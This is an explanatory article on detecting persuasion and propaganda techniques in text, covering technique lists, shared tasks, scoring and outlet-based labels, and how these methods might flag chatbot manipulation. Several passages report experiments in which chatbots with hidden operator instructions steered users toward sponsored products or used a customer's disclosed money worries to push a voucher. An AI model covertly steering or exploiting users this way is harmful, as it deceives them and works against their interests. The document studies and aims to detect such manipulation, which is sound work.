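# Detecting persuasion and propaganda techniques in text, and what it implies for flagging manipulation by chatbots

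## What technique detection does and how it is scored

Technique detection is a task in natural language processing. A system marks the places in a text where the writer uses a technique, which is a named rhetorical device for influencing the reader, such as an insulting label, an appeal to fear or a false choice between two options. Since 2019, researchers have built detectors for news articles, and later for social media posts and memes, to show readers how writers try to influence them.

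The same method could also be used to flag manipulative replies from AI assistants such as ChatGPT. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows why this would be useful. In its experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly designated as sponsored. Among those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. Among those who talked to a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any steering. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%, which was not significantly different from the search page. Most of the effect therefore came from what the chatbot wrote, which is the text a technique detector analyses.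 The commercial setting is realistic, since OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

Persuasion techniques should be easier to detect in news than in chatbot output, but detecting them in news has still been difficult. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot round in which a relatively large number of passages were noticed by only one annotator. Classifiers trained on such labels add their own errors. The same method may therefore be even less reliable on chatbot output.

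### Persuasion, propaganda and manipulation

Persuasion is the broadest of the three terms and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. A doctor who shows a patient trial results is persuading, and so is a dealer who lies about a car.

Propaganda is communication designed to move an audience towards ends its author chose in advance, a definition that goes back to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1938. Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* that propaganda can rest on true or false claims and can serve harmless or even good ends, whereas disinformation is false and aims to harm. Propaganda also normally has a large audience, so the word is a poor fit for an assistant's reply to one reader. However, a company that gives one hidden instruction to an assistant with millions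 of users comes close to producing propaganda.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the harmful part of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and all of them have cases they handle poorly. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the target usually knows what is happening, while defining it as any non-rational influence includes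 graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

An annotator using a list of news techniques would correctly label the smoking warning an appeal to fear. But the fear suits the danger, and on one version of the trickery account, an emotion is faulty only when it does not suit the situation. On that version, whether the warning manipulates anyone depends on how dangerous smoking is, which a detector cannot determine from the wording alone.

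Intent is also hard to recover from a single text. Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues argue that software can find techniques directly in a text, while identifying the intent behind a campaign takes evidence from beyond it, for instance about the accounts that spread the message. The book experiment contains a neat illustration. Salvi and colleagues also ran a version of their persuading chatbot with a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning. If hiddenness is what makes influence manipulative, the label changes the verdict, although the chatbot was still trying to sell the same books. (In practice the label did little: 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored title.)

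A reply can also manipulate without using any technique on the news lists. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, give the example of an airline customer who asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. With no hidden goal, the assistant recommends the refund every time. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it. The wording is mild, even sympathetic, and a reply that merely sympathised would share most of it. By their definition, the reply is exploitative because it uses the customer's disclosure to promote the option the operator wants.

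The presence of a technique also doesn't show how much a reader's beliefs changed. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured belief change in 1,035 people who had talked to chatbots, some of which had hidden aims. They then applied the prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation and judging persuasion, and the results did not correlate with the size of the changes. A flag is evidence about wording, and any conclusion about intent or harm needs further evidence.

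### Document, sentence and span

Detectors differ in how much text a single label covers. One invented example is a sentence from a news article: "The council's disgraceful budget will leave every family in this town begging for bread." Another is an assistant's reply to a user who asked how to cancel a repair plan: "You can cancel at any time from the settings page. Most people in your position keep the plan, though, and you would be on your own if something broke." A system could produce the following output for these examples.

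| Level | News article | Assistant reply |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Whole article: propaganda | Whole reply: contains a technique |
| Sentence | This sentence: contains a technique | First sentence: no technique. Second sentence: contains a technique |
| Span | "disgraceful" (characters 14–24): loaded language. "will leave every family in this town begging for bread" (33–86): appeal to fear | "Most people in your position keep the plan" (51–92): bandwagon. "you would be on your own if something broke" (107–149): appeal to fear |

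A span is a continuous stretch of characters. The character counts here start at zero and include spaces. Loaded language means words with strong emotional implications, and bandwagon means urging a choice because everyone else makes it. Annotators could disagree even on these short texts. A second annotator might label the long news span as exaggeration, or start it at "begging".

The reply also shows that the detector's output is little help in judging whether a text is manipulative. The second sentence would be fair advice if the user's boiler were fifteen years old and most owners of that model did keep the plan. But the labels in the table would be the same if the seller had told the assistant to prevent cancellations and the assistant had invented the claim about other customers.

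Early work on detecting propaganda in text mainly classified whole documents. In *Fine-Tuned Neural Models for Propaganda Detection at the Sentence and Fragment levels*, Alhindi, Pfeiffer and Muresan (2019) argued that to explain why an article is propagandistic, a model has to find specific techniques in its sentences or even its words. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) describes a competition with a task at each of these levels. Systems had to decide whether each sentence contained propaganda in the first task, and find the exact propagandistic fragments and label each with one of 18 techniques in the second.

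A chat window could highlight the spans that a detector flags in an assistant's replies. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that puts a small tag under a suspect reply. A user who opens the reply sees the phrase highlighted and the tactic named. The tags came from the manipulative agent's own plan, because the classifier the researchers piloted hardly agreed with human annotators.

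### Labels, competitions and models

Every detector depends on texts that people have marked, called training data, from which it learns the task. Developers score its output against the gold label, which is the final human label. Gold labels are less certain than the name suggests. For the SemEval-2020 corpus, two annotators labelled each article separately, then discussed the doubtful cases with a third person, called a consolidator. Where the annotators had disagreed, the gold label records the outcome of that discussion, and system output that matches the rejected label counts as wrong.

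Researchers often compare systems in shared tasks, public competitions in which many teams work on the same data. The organisers publish training texts with their gold labels, withhold the labels of a test set, and score every team on that set. For SemEval-2020 Task 11, 250 teams registered and 44 submitted results on the test set, with only a few days between receiving the test texts and the deadline. The organisers released the input for naming techniques later than the input for finding spans, because it would have given away the spans. Since all teams are scored on the same test set, results are comparable within a shared task, but usually not across tasks, where the texts, the list of techniques and the scoring rule may differ.

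Detection systems come in two main kinds. A trained classifier is a model whose weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, its developers have adjusted using labelled examples. Teams typically start with a model such as BERT, which has already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and train it further on the marked spans. A prompted model is a general language model that labels text using definitions of the techniques given in a prompt. It needs no training on labelled examples, and a developer can change the list of techniques by editing the prompt. But the model may label loaded language differently from the annotators, and someone still has to label a test set to find out.

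### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set has 100 sentences and 10 of them contain a technique. A system flags 12 sentences, and 6 of the flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 6 out of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

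Accuracy, the share of all sentences that the system gets right, would be a poor substitute. The system in the example makes 10 errors (6 false flags and 4 misses), so its accuracy is 90%. A system that never flagged anything would also make 10 errors and reach 90%.

The harmonic mean matters because it stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A system that flagged all 100 sentences would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. Their ordinary average, 0.55, would put this useless system level with the first one, but its F1 is only 0.18. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, though users may care more about one than the other. Someone reading flags in a chat window suffers from low precision, while a regulator searching for bad conduct may care more about what the system missed.

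Scoring spans requires an extra rule, because a system can find the right passage but mark the wrong boundaries. The SemEval-2020 organisers gave credit for partial overlap. If the gold span is "disgraceful" and the system marks "disgraceful budget", 11 of the 18 marked characters are correct, and F1 for that pair alone is about 0.76, whereas exact matching would give zero.

There are two ways to calculate a single F1 score across several techniques. Micro-F1 pools all cases, so common techniques dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual techniques, so each technique counts equally, however rare it is. Suppose a system labels 100 spans as loaded language, but only 90 are loaded language and the other 10 are straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's claim). Micro-F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1 is about 0.47, the average of 0.95 for loaded language and zero for straw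 man. Micro-F1 equals accuracy here, as it does whenever each span has exactly one gold label and receives exactly one prediction, because every wrong label is both a false positive for one technique and a miss for another. News data are also skewed towards loaded language, which is about twice as frequent as the next technique in the SemEval-2020 corpus. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported F1 score is micro or macro.

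All these measures require a yes-or-no answer from the detector. Many detectors produce a score instead, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a text. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 100% is perfect ranking and 50% is chance. Jiang and colleagues balanced their test sets so that the customer's message alone gave no clue to the label of the reply. As a check, they gave a classifier only the message, and its AUROC was exactly 50.0%. AUROC does not account for the base rate, the share of all examined texts that contain what the detector looks for. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore produce mostly false flags when it runs on ordinary conversations in which the technique is rare.

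## Choosing the techniques to label

To detect techniques, a developer first needs a list of them, but scholars have never agreed on one. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) counted seven techniques in one classic source, at least 24 in another and 69 in the Wikipedia article on the subject. They attributed the differences mainly to authors ignoring some techniques or defining others so broadly that they cover related ones. Clyde Miller, who co-founded an American institute for the study of propaganda in the 1930s, wrote the shortest of these lists. Several of its techniques are still in the lists that detectors use today.

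### The seven devices

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis operated from 1937 to 1942. Its founders feared that propaganda was weakening the public's ability to think critically. Its staff at Columbia University's Teachers College sent bulletins to subscribers and teaching materials to schools. The institute became best known for its list of seven propaganda devices.

| Device | What the speaker does | Invented example |
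|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Attaches a bad label to a person or idea | "My opponent is a crook's errand boy." |
| Glittering generality | Attaches a word for a virtue | "This is a bill for freedom and honest work." |
| Transfer | Borrows the standing of a respected symbol | A candidate announces a tax plan in front of an altar. |
| Testimonial | Has a well-known person vouch for something | "A famous film star says the treaty is sound." |
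| Plain folks | Poses as an ordinary person like the listener | "I grew up on a farm, same as you." |
| Card stacking | Selects only the facts on one side | A leaflet lists the three factories that opened and omits the five that closed. |
| Bandwagon | Urges people to join because everyone else has | "The whole county is voting yes." |

The institute's staff marked parts of a speech with an icon for the propaganda device they found there, much as annotators do now. The 1939 book *The Fine Art of Propaganda* took its examples from the radio talks of Father Coughlin, who the institute believed had borrowed anti-democratic methods from abroad.

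Critics objected that these lessons encouraged destructive scepticism more than reflection. A pupil who has learned to spot testimonials can use the skill to dismiss any speech that cites another person. Others called the scheme too simple, because many messages fitted more than one device and because it ignored the speaker's credibility and differences between listeners. Later annotation schemes dealt with the overlap by allowing several labels on one passage. A detector that sees only the text still ignores speakers and listeners, since it gives the same words the same label whoever writes or reads them.

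The war made the institute's neutrality hard to sustain. In its last bulletin, in January 1942, the institute warned that people could easily misunderstand a dispassionate analysis of all propaganda, "good" and "bad", during an emergency. A government selling war bonds also uses bandwagon and transfer, and an analyst applying the seven devices had no way to mark that use as acceptable.

### Eighteen techniques, then fourteen

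For their 2019 corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues chose 18 techniques from Miller's list and longer ones, keeping only those that occur in news articles and that a reader can judge from the text itself. They kept name calling and bandwagon under their own names and made testimonial part of appeal to authority. They left out plain folks, which is also missing from the later lists, although a chatbot that wrote "as a fellow parent, I'd pick this one" would be using it.

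Professional annotators then found 7,485 instances in 451 articles. Loaded language and name calling made up just over half of them. Straw man had only 15 instances, while bandwagon and obfuscation (deliberately unclear wording) had 17 each. A classifier can learn little from 15 examples, and a test set would contain too few of them to reliably measure what it had learned.

For this reason, Da San Martino and colleagues cut the list to 14 for SemEval-2020. They merged straw man and red herring (introducing irrelevant material) with whataboutism, because all three divert attention from the actual argument. They also merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, which discredits an idea by linking it to a hated group, and dropped obfuscation because it resembled no other technique.

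The first merger would make sense to an ordinary reader, but the second is harder to defend outside a competition. "Everyone is buying it" and "Hitler did that too" both point to who else approves of something, one to recommend it and the other to discredit it. A user who saw the combined label on a chatbot's reply couldn't tell which one the detector had found.

The annotators had used all 18 labels, so the organisers could merge techniques by renaming them. Splitting a broad label takes much more work, because someone has to reread every passage that carries it. A developer who is unsure how detailed to make a list is therefore better off starting with the more detailed version, provided annotators can tell its techniques apart.

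### Additions for memes and European news

*Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) added four techniques to the 18. Smears and glittering generalities apply to both text and images. Transfer and appeal to strong emotions apply only to images, as when a meme puts two Republican politicians next to a hammer and sickle. Glittering generalities and transfer were two of the institute's seven devices, and they came back when researchers looked at pictures as well as articles. The definition of a smear is weak because it describes an attempt to damage a reputation "by propounding negative propaganda", which leaves annotators to decide what propaganda is.

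The list of 23 comes from annotation guidelines for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which analyses online news in many languages. In *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) restored all 18 techniques from 2019, kept smears and added four more: appeal to hypocrisy, appeal to values, appeal to time and slippery slope. They also sorted the techniques into six groups. An attack on reputation targets a person or organisation instead of the topic. A justification supports a claim with an appeal, such as one to fear or authority. Distraction draws attention away from the argument, and simplification reduces a problem to too few causes, consequences or choices. A call urges the reader to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording uses emotive, exaggerated or confusing language.

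An annotator who is sure that a passage distracts from the topic, but not how, can label it with the group name, "distraction". Persuasive passages that fit none of the definitions can be labeled "other".

The table uses the 2023 names and shows how the three earlier lists treated each technique.

| Group | Technique (2023) | What the text does | 18 (2019) | 14 (2020) | 22 (memes, 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
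| Attack on reputation | Name calling or labelling | Attaches an insulting or flattering label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Guilt by association (reductio ad Hitlerum) | Links the target to a hated group | Yes | With bandwagon | Yes |
| | Casting doubt | Questions credibility or competence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Appeal to hypocrisy | Accuses the target of inconsistency | Under whataboutism | Under whataboutism | Under whataboutism |
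| | Questioning the reputation (smears) | Attacks moral character | No | No | Yes |
| Justification | Flag-waving | Appeals to group pride or benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Appeal to authority | Rests a claim on who supports it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Appeal to popularity (bandwagon) | Rests a claim on how many agree | Yes | With guilt by association | Yes |
| | Appeal to values | Links an idea to values such as fairness or tradition | No | No | Partly, as glittering generalities |
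| | Appeal to fear, prejudice | Uses fear of an idea or its alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distraction | Straw man | Refutes a distorted version of a claim | Yes | With the next two | Yes |
| | Red herring | Introduces an irrelevant topic | Yes | Merged | Yes |
| | Whataboutism | Answers criticism with a counter-accusation | Yes | Merged | Yes |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification | Names one cause where there are several | Yes | Yes | Yes |
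| | False dilemma or no choice | Offers two options, or one, where there are more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Consequential oversimplification (slippery slope) | Predicts a chain of consequences without proof | No | No | No |
| Call | Slogans | Uses a brief, striking phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Conversation killer (thought-terminating cliché) | Closes discussion with a stock phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
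| | Appeal to time | Argues that the moment for action has come | No | No | No |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language | Uses emotionally charged words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Obfuscation | Is deliberately unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem larger or smaller than it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Repetition | Repeats a message until the audience accepts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
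| Memes only | Transfer; appeal to strong emotions | Work through the image | No | No | Yes |

The 2023 list became a common reference point. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to identify the list's techniques in each paragraph of an article, and 41 teams submitted results. For a later competition on Slavic languages, *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task* extended the list to 25 techniques by adding false equivalence and appeal to pity.

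### Judging a technique from the text alone

Card stacking, or giving only one side's facts, is absent from the news lists because annotators must be able to identify each technique from the article alone. To identify card stacking, they would have to compare the article with other sources. Da San Martino and colleagues kept this rule in 2020, and it is a sensible way to save work for a team annotating hundreds of articles.

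Excluding card stacking matters more for assistants than for news. A reply that recommends a phone contract and leaves out the exit fee fits none of the 23 techniques. But card stacking was excluded for a practical reason, which is that news annotators lacked the facts needed to spot what an article left out. An auditor of a shop's assistant may have those facts, since the shop's prices and terms are on file.

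The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because some techniques take outside knowledge to judge. A false dilemma presents only one or two options when more exist, and an example in the European guidelines is the claim that there is no alternative to Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. An annotator who had never heard of another vaccine could recognise the claim's form but couldn't know that it was a false dilemma. Exaggeration raises the same problem, because whether a claim exaggerates depends on how large the thing really is.

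Piskorski and colleagues tell annotators to look for a logical pattern and not to use outside knowledge. They found that annotators with experience in journalism or fact-checking often marked a passage as simplification because it left out relevant information, rather than because it matched the pattern in the definition. Their instruction makes the task more uniform, but annotators can't follow it completely. "Petrol prices rose because of the president" and "the bridge fell because a ship hit it" have the same form, and an annotator needs outside knowledge to judge that the first probably leaves out other causes and the second may not.

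### How whataboutism changed

The 2019 to 2021 lists define whataboutism as accusing an opponent of hypocrisy without disproving their argument. One example from the news corpus describes President Trump, "who himself avoided national military service", as beating the war drums over North Korea.

In 2023, Piskorski and colleagues separated appeal to hypocrisy from whataboutism and put them in different groups. Appeal to hypocrisy, classed as an attack on reputation, points out a double standard on the same topic. In their example, a president calls on others to resign after a failure but won't resign himself. Whataboutism, classed as a distraction, brings in something irrelevant, as in the complaint that a president who "wasn't even elected" can't handle a crisis. That complaint doesn't accuse anyone of hypocrisy, so it doesn't fit the older definition of whataboutism. Confusingly, the new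 definition still opens with the old sentence about charging an opponent with hypocrisy.

Under the 2023 rules, the passage about military service looks like an appeal to hypocrisy, because it contrasts Trump's talk of war with his own record on war. A classifier that had learned the older labels perfectly would then lose marks on newer data for applying them. Scores for "whataboutism" from the two periods therefore measure different things under the same name.

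Distinguishing appeal to hypocrisy from whataboutism would be useful in a chat. Suppose a customer complains that a subscription is too expensive. An assistant could reply, "You told me you spend more than that on coffee", which is an appeal to hypocrisy. Or it could reply, "Our competitors have had data leaks", which is whataboutism. Under the 2020 list, both replies would get the same merged label, although only the first uses something the customer disclosed against them.

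### Legitimate uses of the same devices

Many of these devices are also part of honest argument. People rely on authority whenever they follow a doctor's advice, and debates about justice normally appeal to values. In their guidelines, Piskorski and colleagues illustrate appeal to values with a French sentence that calls Putin's offensive unacceptable under international law. For appeal to time, they quote Martin Luther King's 1963 speech, in which he says that now is the time "to make real the promises of democracy". A detector would be wrong to warn readers that King was manipulating them.

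The SemEval-2020 guide from Da San Martino and colleagues tried to limit appeal to authority to its faulty uses. It treats deferring to an expert as reasonable unless the expert's word is the sole justification, as in the argument that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins says so. The 2023 guidelines include both valid and invalid authorities, though they state that citing a valid one is not a fallacy. The technique then differs from ordinary sourcing in having a tone that relies on the authority's weight. That distinction is hard to make in an assistant's reply, where "cardiologists recommend this" may be the most useful sentence.

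The guidelines answer the objection by not treating a label as an accusation. A true claim can contain a technique, annotators must keep their own opinions out of the decision, and they should leave a passage unmarked if they are in doubt. Preliminary experiments for the 2019 corpus support this approach. Da San Martino and colleagues found that average annotators couldn't set aside their own views and were unlikely to recognise clearly propagandistic text as propaganda when they agreed with it. Those views have less influence when annotators are asked whether a passage fits a pattern than when they are asked whether it is unfair.

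This answer works for research on how often a pattern occurs. It doesn't work for a warning to users, because it defends the label against the charge of unfairness by dropping any claim that the passage is unfair. It also conflicts with the guidelines' own vocabulary, which files loaded language under "manipulative wording" and calls it a fallacy. A reader who sees only the label will therefore take it as the accusation that the instructions disclaim. A tool that flags an assistant for manipulation also needs to test whether the appeal is justified, and the lists made for chatbots have to deal with that.

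### What a label claims

A technique label means that a passage fits one definition in a particular list. It doesn't establish whether the passage is true, what the writer intended or how readers reacted. Dimitrov and colleagues chose not to label memes as propagandistic or not, because that would require determining intent. Some technique definitions still depend on intent, however. Obfuscation has to be "deliberately" unclear, so an annotator who applies the definition literally must guess whether a sentence is unclear on purpose or just badly written.

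A label also doesn't show who is using the technique. The European guidelines give two examples about the war in Ukraine. In the first, an article quotes Putin's claim that Ukrainian Nazis will invade Russia unless he acts first. Annotators should label this an appeal to fear, even though the argument is Putin's and not the journalist's. In the second, the writer says that Putin is using fear to justify the war, and annotators should label this an attack on reputation. An assistant's summary of Putin's claim would therefore get the first label, and a warning to the user about his scare tactics could get the second. A monitor for assistants has to separate quotation and criticism from the assistant's own persuasion, or it will penalise replies that help users recognise manipulation.

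The names of the techniques can mislead. Piskorski and colleagues observed that annotators often relied on the name alone, although they had the full definitions, and overused the label as a result. Descriptive names that included common synonyms helped, which is why bandwagon became "appeal to popularity (bandwagon)". A clear name matters even more for a chat user who sees a tag under a reply, because they have no guidelines to consult.

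## Labelling articles by the reputation of their outlet

Marking techniques by hand is slow, and the annotators of the 2019 corpus covered only 451 articles. A much faster way to get training data is to take a list of news outlets that someone has already rated and give every article its outlet's rating. Every article from a site rated as a propaganda outlet is then labelled propaganda, without anyone reading it. This is distant supervision, which means labelling a text using something already known about it, here its publisher, instead of reading it. Researchers who study online news at scale often see no alternative. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025), for instance, relies on ratings of whole web domains because judging millions of pages individually isn't feasible.

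These labels cover whole articles, so a classifier trained on them can't name a technique or mark a span. Some labels are wrong, since a propaganda outlet may publish weather reports and a respected newspaper may publish angry columns. A classifier can also score well on such labels just by recognising the outlets.

### Four classes of article

In *Truth of Varying Shades*, Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017) sorted articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The trusted articles came from Gigaword, an archive of news agency and newspaper reports. The rest came from seven sites that US News & World Report had classified, and all the propaganda came from two of them, Natural News and Activist Report.

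Rashkin and colleagues trained their classifier on articles from one outlet for each of the three unreliable classes and on part of Gigaword. The classifier counted single words and sequences of two or three words, with extra weight for those that were frequent in one article but rare in the others. It chose a class by adding up a learned weight for each word or sequence. Its F1 was 0.91 on other articles from the same outlets and 0.65 on articles from outlets that were not in the training data, compared with 0.26 for random guessing.

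The words with the highest weights help explain the drop. For propaganda, they included "truth" and "freedom", which might appear in propaganda anywhere, but also "vaccines" and "syria", topics that one site may cover heavily and another ignore. For trusted news, they included "washington" and "on monday", which are typical of agency reports, whether or not they are reliable.

### Proppy and the QProp corpus

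In *Proppy*, Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) suspected that a classifier trained on word counts mostly learned to recognise an article's topic and source. Rashkin's corpus didn't record which outlet each article came from, so they built one that did, QProp. They labelled its articles using the outlet ratings on the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Of QProp's 51,294 articles, 5,737 come from ten outlets that MBFC listed as propagandistic, and the rest come from 94 outlets across the political spectrum. About half of the articles labelled propaganda come from two sites, Freedom Outpost and FrontPage Magazine.

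Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues kept the same type of classifier and varied the features, the properties of the text it can use. Besides word sequences, they tried counts of words from lists (of swear words and hedges, for example), measures of vocabulary and reading difficulty, and NELA, a ready-made set of 130 measures, including sentiment and bias. They also tried sequences of three characters, which capture writing habits such as word endings and punctuation.

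The best combination of features reached an F1 of 0.83 on QProp's test set. But Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues had divided each outlet's articles between training and test data, so the classifier had been trained on articles from every outlet in the test set. In a separate experiment, they trained on half of the outlets and tested on the other half. The table compares the two kinds of test. Four-class scores are macro-F1, and two-class scores are F1 for propaganda.

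| Corpus and task | Features | Outlets seen in training | Outlets not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin's corpus, four classes | Word sequences | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| | Character sequences | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Rashkin's corpus, propaganda or not | Word sequences | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| | Character sequences | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| QProp, propaganda or not | Word sequences | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| | Character sequences | 0.82 | 0.64 |

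Every score is lower on unseen outlets. The exact size of the drop on QProp means little, because the two tests used different articles and the classifiers had less training data for the one on unseen outlets. Both classifiers still learned something that carried over to new outlets, since they scored above the F1 of about 0.20 that a system would get by flagging every article in the held-out QProp test.

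Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues concluded that style matters more than topic and that style features always beat word features. The QProp results support the first claim but contradict the second, because with four classes, word sequences did better than character sequences on unseen outlets. Character sequences also aren't purely stylistic, since "ump" is a good sign that an article mentions Trump. If the propagandistic outlets share a political side, as FrontPage Magazine and the anti-immigration site VDARE do, a classifier can learn to recognise the subjects that side writes about and still do well on unseen outlets.

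Training on more propagandistic outlets improved results. With one such outlet in the training data, the classifier using character sequences scored an average of 0.35 on unseen outlets, and the score varied widely with the choice of outlet. With five, it reached 0.64. Some of that gain probably came from the extra articles that each added outlet supplied.

The higher figures have circulated more widely. The short paper that presents the system's website, also titled *Proppy* (Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2019), reports an F1 of 0.97 on Rashkin's corpus and doesn't mention unseen outlets. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) cites the 0.83 when it applies Proppy to articles shared on Twitter. The 0.66 that nearly the same features scored on unseen outlets would have been a better guide for articles from outlets outside QProp.

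### How a classifier learns the outlet

Suppose an outlet ends every article with an invitation to join its "patriot newsletter", and a developer labels all its articles as propaganda, including the weather reports. During training, the classifier gives the most weight to whatever best separates the articles labelled propaganda from the rest. The newsletter invitation gets a large weight because it appears in all of the outlet's articles and nowhere else. Appeals to fear get less weight because they appear in only some of the outlet's articles and also in some articles from other outlets.

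The developer then picks test articles at random. Many come from the same outlet and end with the same line, so the classifier labels them correctly without using anything related to propaganda. The failure shows only when the developer tests the classifier on an outlet that was absent from training. Those articles lack the line, and the classifier misses their appeals to fear because it never had to learn to detect them.

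Deleting the line leaves many other traces of the outlet. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular fake-news corpus in which all the genuine articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. The subject field alone predicted every label, because the two classes used different subject names. When Verma removed both clues and thousands of duplicates, F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. It was still 0.93 after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the highest weights. The remaining signal was spread across the editorial style, so deleting any list of words would not have removed it.

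The problem was worse with a more powerful model. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored higher than the simple classifier on the original corpus, but its score fell further when Verma tested both on new subjects. On LIAR, a separate collection of political claims, all of Verma's models were close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. Verma calls this the decisive test, but LIAR contains short statements instead of articles, which may explain part of the failure. Testing on unseen outlets would have been a clearer test, but this corpus doesn't allow it because all its genuine articles come from the same agency.

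If a corpus has enough outlets, the remedy is to put all of each outlet's articles in either the training data or the test data. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that accuracy fell by more than 10% for every model tested when the data was split this way. It also recommends splitting the data by date and trying a very simple model first to see how easy the corpus is.

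Testing a classifier on unseen outlets can also give reassuring results. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) describes a system that sorts French articles into seven subject areas. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on four outlets that were absent from training, which is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised the house style of *Le Monde*. However, its labels came from the section names in the articles' web addresses, and when people read 40 articles from the economy sections, they agreed with the label for only 22. A good score on unseen outlets therefore doesn't show that the labels were right.

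### The quality of the ratings

QProp's labels depend on MBFC, which Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues described as a group of volunteers. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) describe its ratings as the opinions of a single person and report that they found no study that adequately disclosed this. MBFC itself warns that its method is "not a tested scientific method". It published little about its scoring until it introduced detailed rubrics in 2025, long after QProp used its labels. Under the current rules, an outlet loses credibility points if its country has little press freedom, whatever the outlet publishes.

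Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also argue, more politically, that the ratings reflect the views of a ruling class. A reader can reject that argument and still accept that the ratings are poorly documented. Researchers continue to use them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), for instance, uses them to judge the sources that AI search tools cite.

Some papers use better ratings. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) uses NewsGuard, whose trained journalists score outlets on nine criteria, and cites evidence that these scores are stable over time and agree with other rating sets. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a score that covers 11,520 domains and combines six databases, so the score doesn't depend on a single rater. Asking a language model to rate the outlets would be cheaper still. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models' ratings matched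 NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of unreliable outlets, but the models tended to overrate or underrate outlets depending on the outlets' politics.

These alternatives measure reliability, but an outlet can get its facts right while pushing an agenda. *Friends as Sensors* also points out that NewsGuard's scores don't measure the accuracy of individual articles. This limitation matters more for a tool that warns a reader about one article than for a study of millions of shared links, where errors on single articles may partly cancel out.

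### What people found when they read the articles

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) checked some of QProp's labels before using the corpus to train a detector. They drew 250 articles at random from the propaganda class and 250 from the other. Three annotators labelled them independently, one reading all 500 and the other two reading 250 each. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was about 0.6 at first and about 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the articles.

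Jose and colleagues kept only the articles on which two annotators agreed, which left 135 examples of propaganda and 346 of non-propaganda. Since only 250 articles in the sample came from ordinary outlets, at least 96 of those 346 must have come from propagandistic ones. The annotators therefore rejected at least 38% of the propaganda labels they checked. If the sample is typical, they would also reject the labels of more than 2,000 of the 5,737 articles that QProp labels as propaganda.

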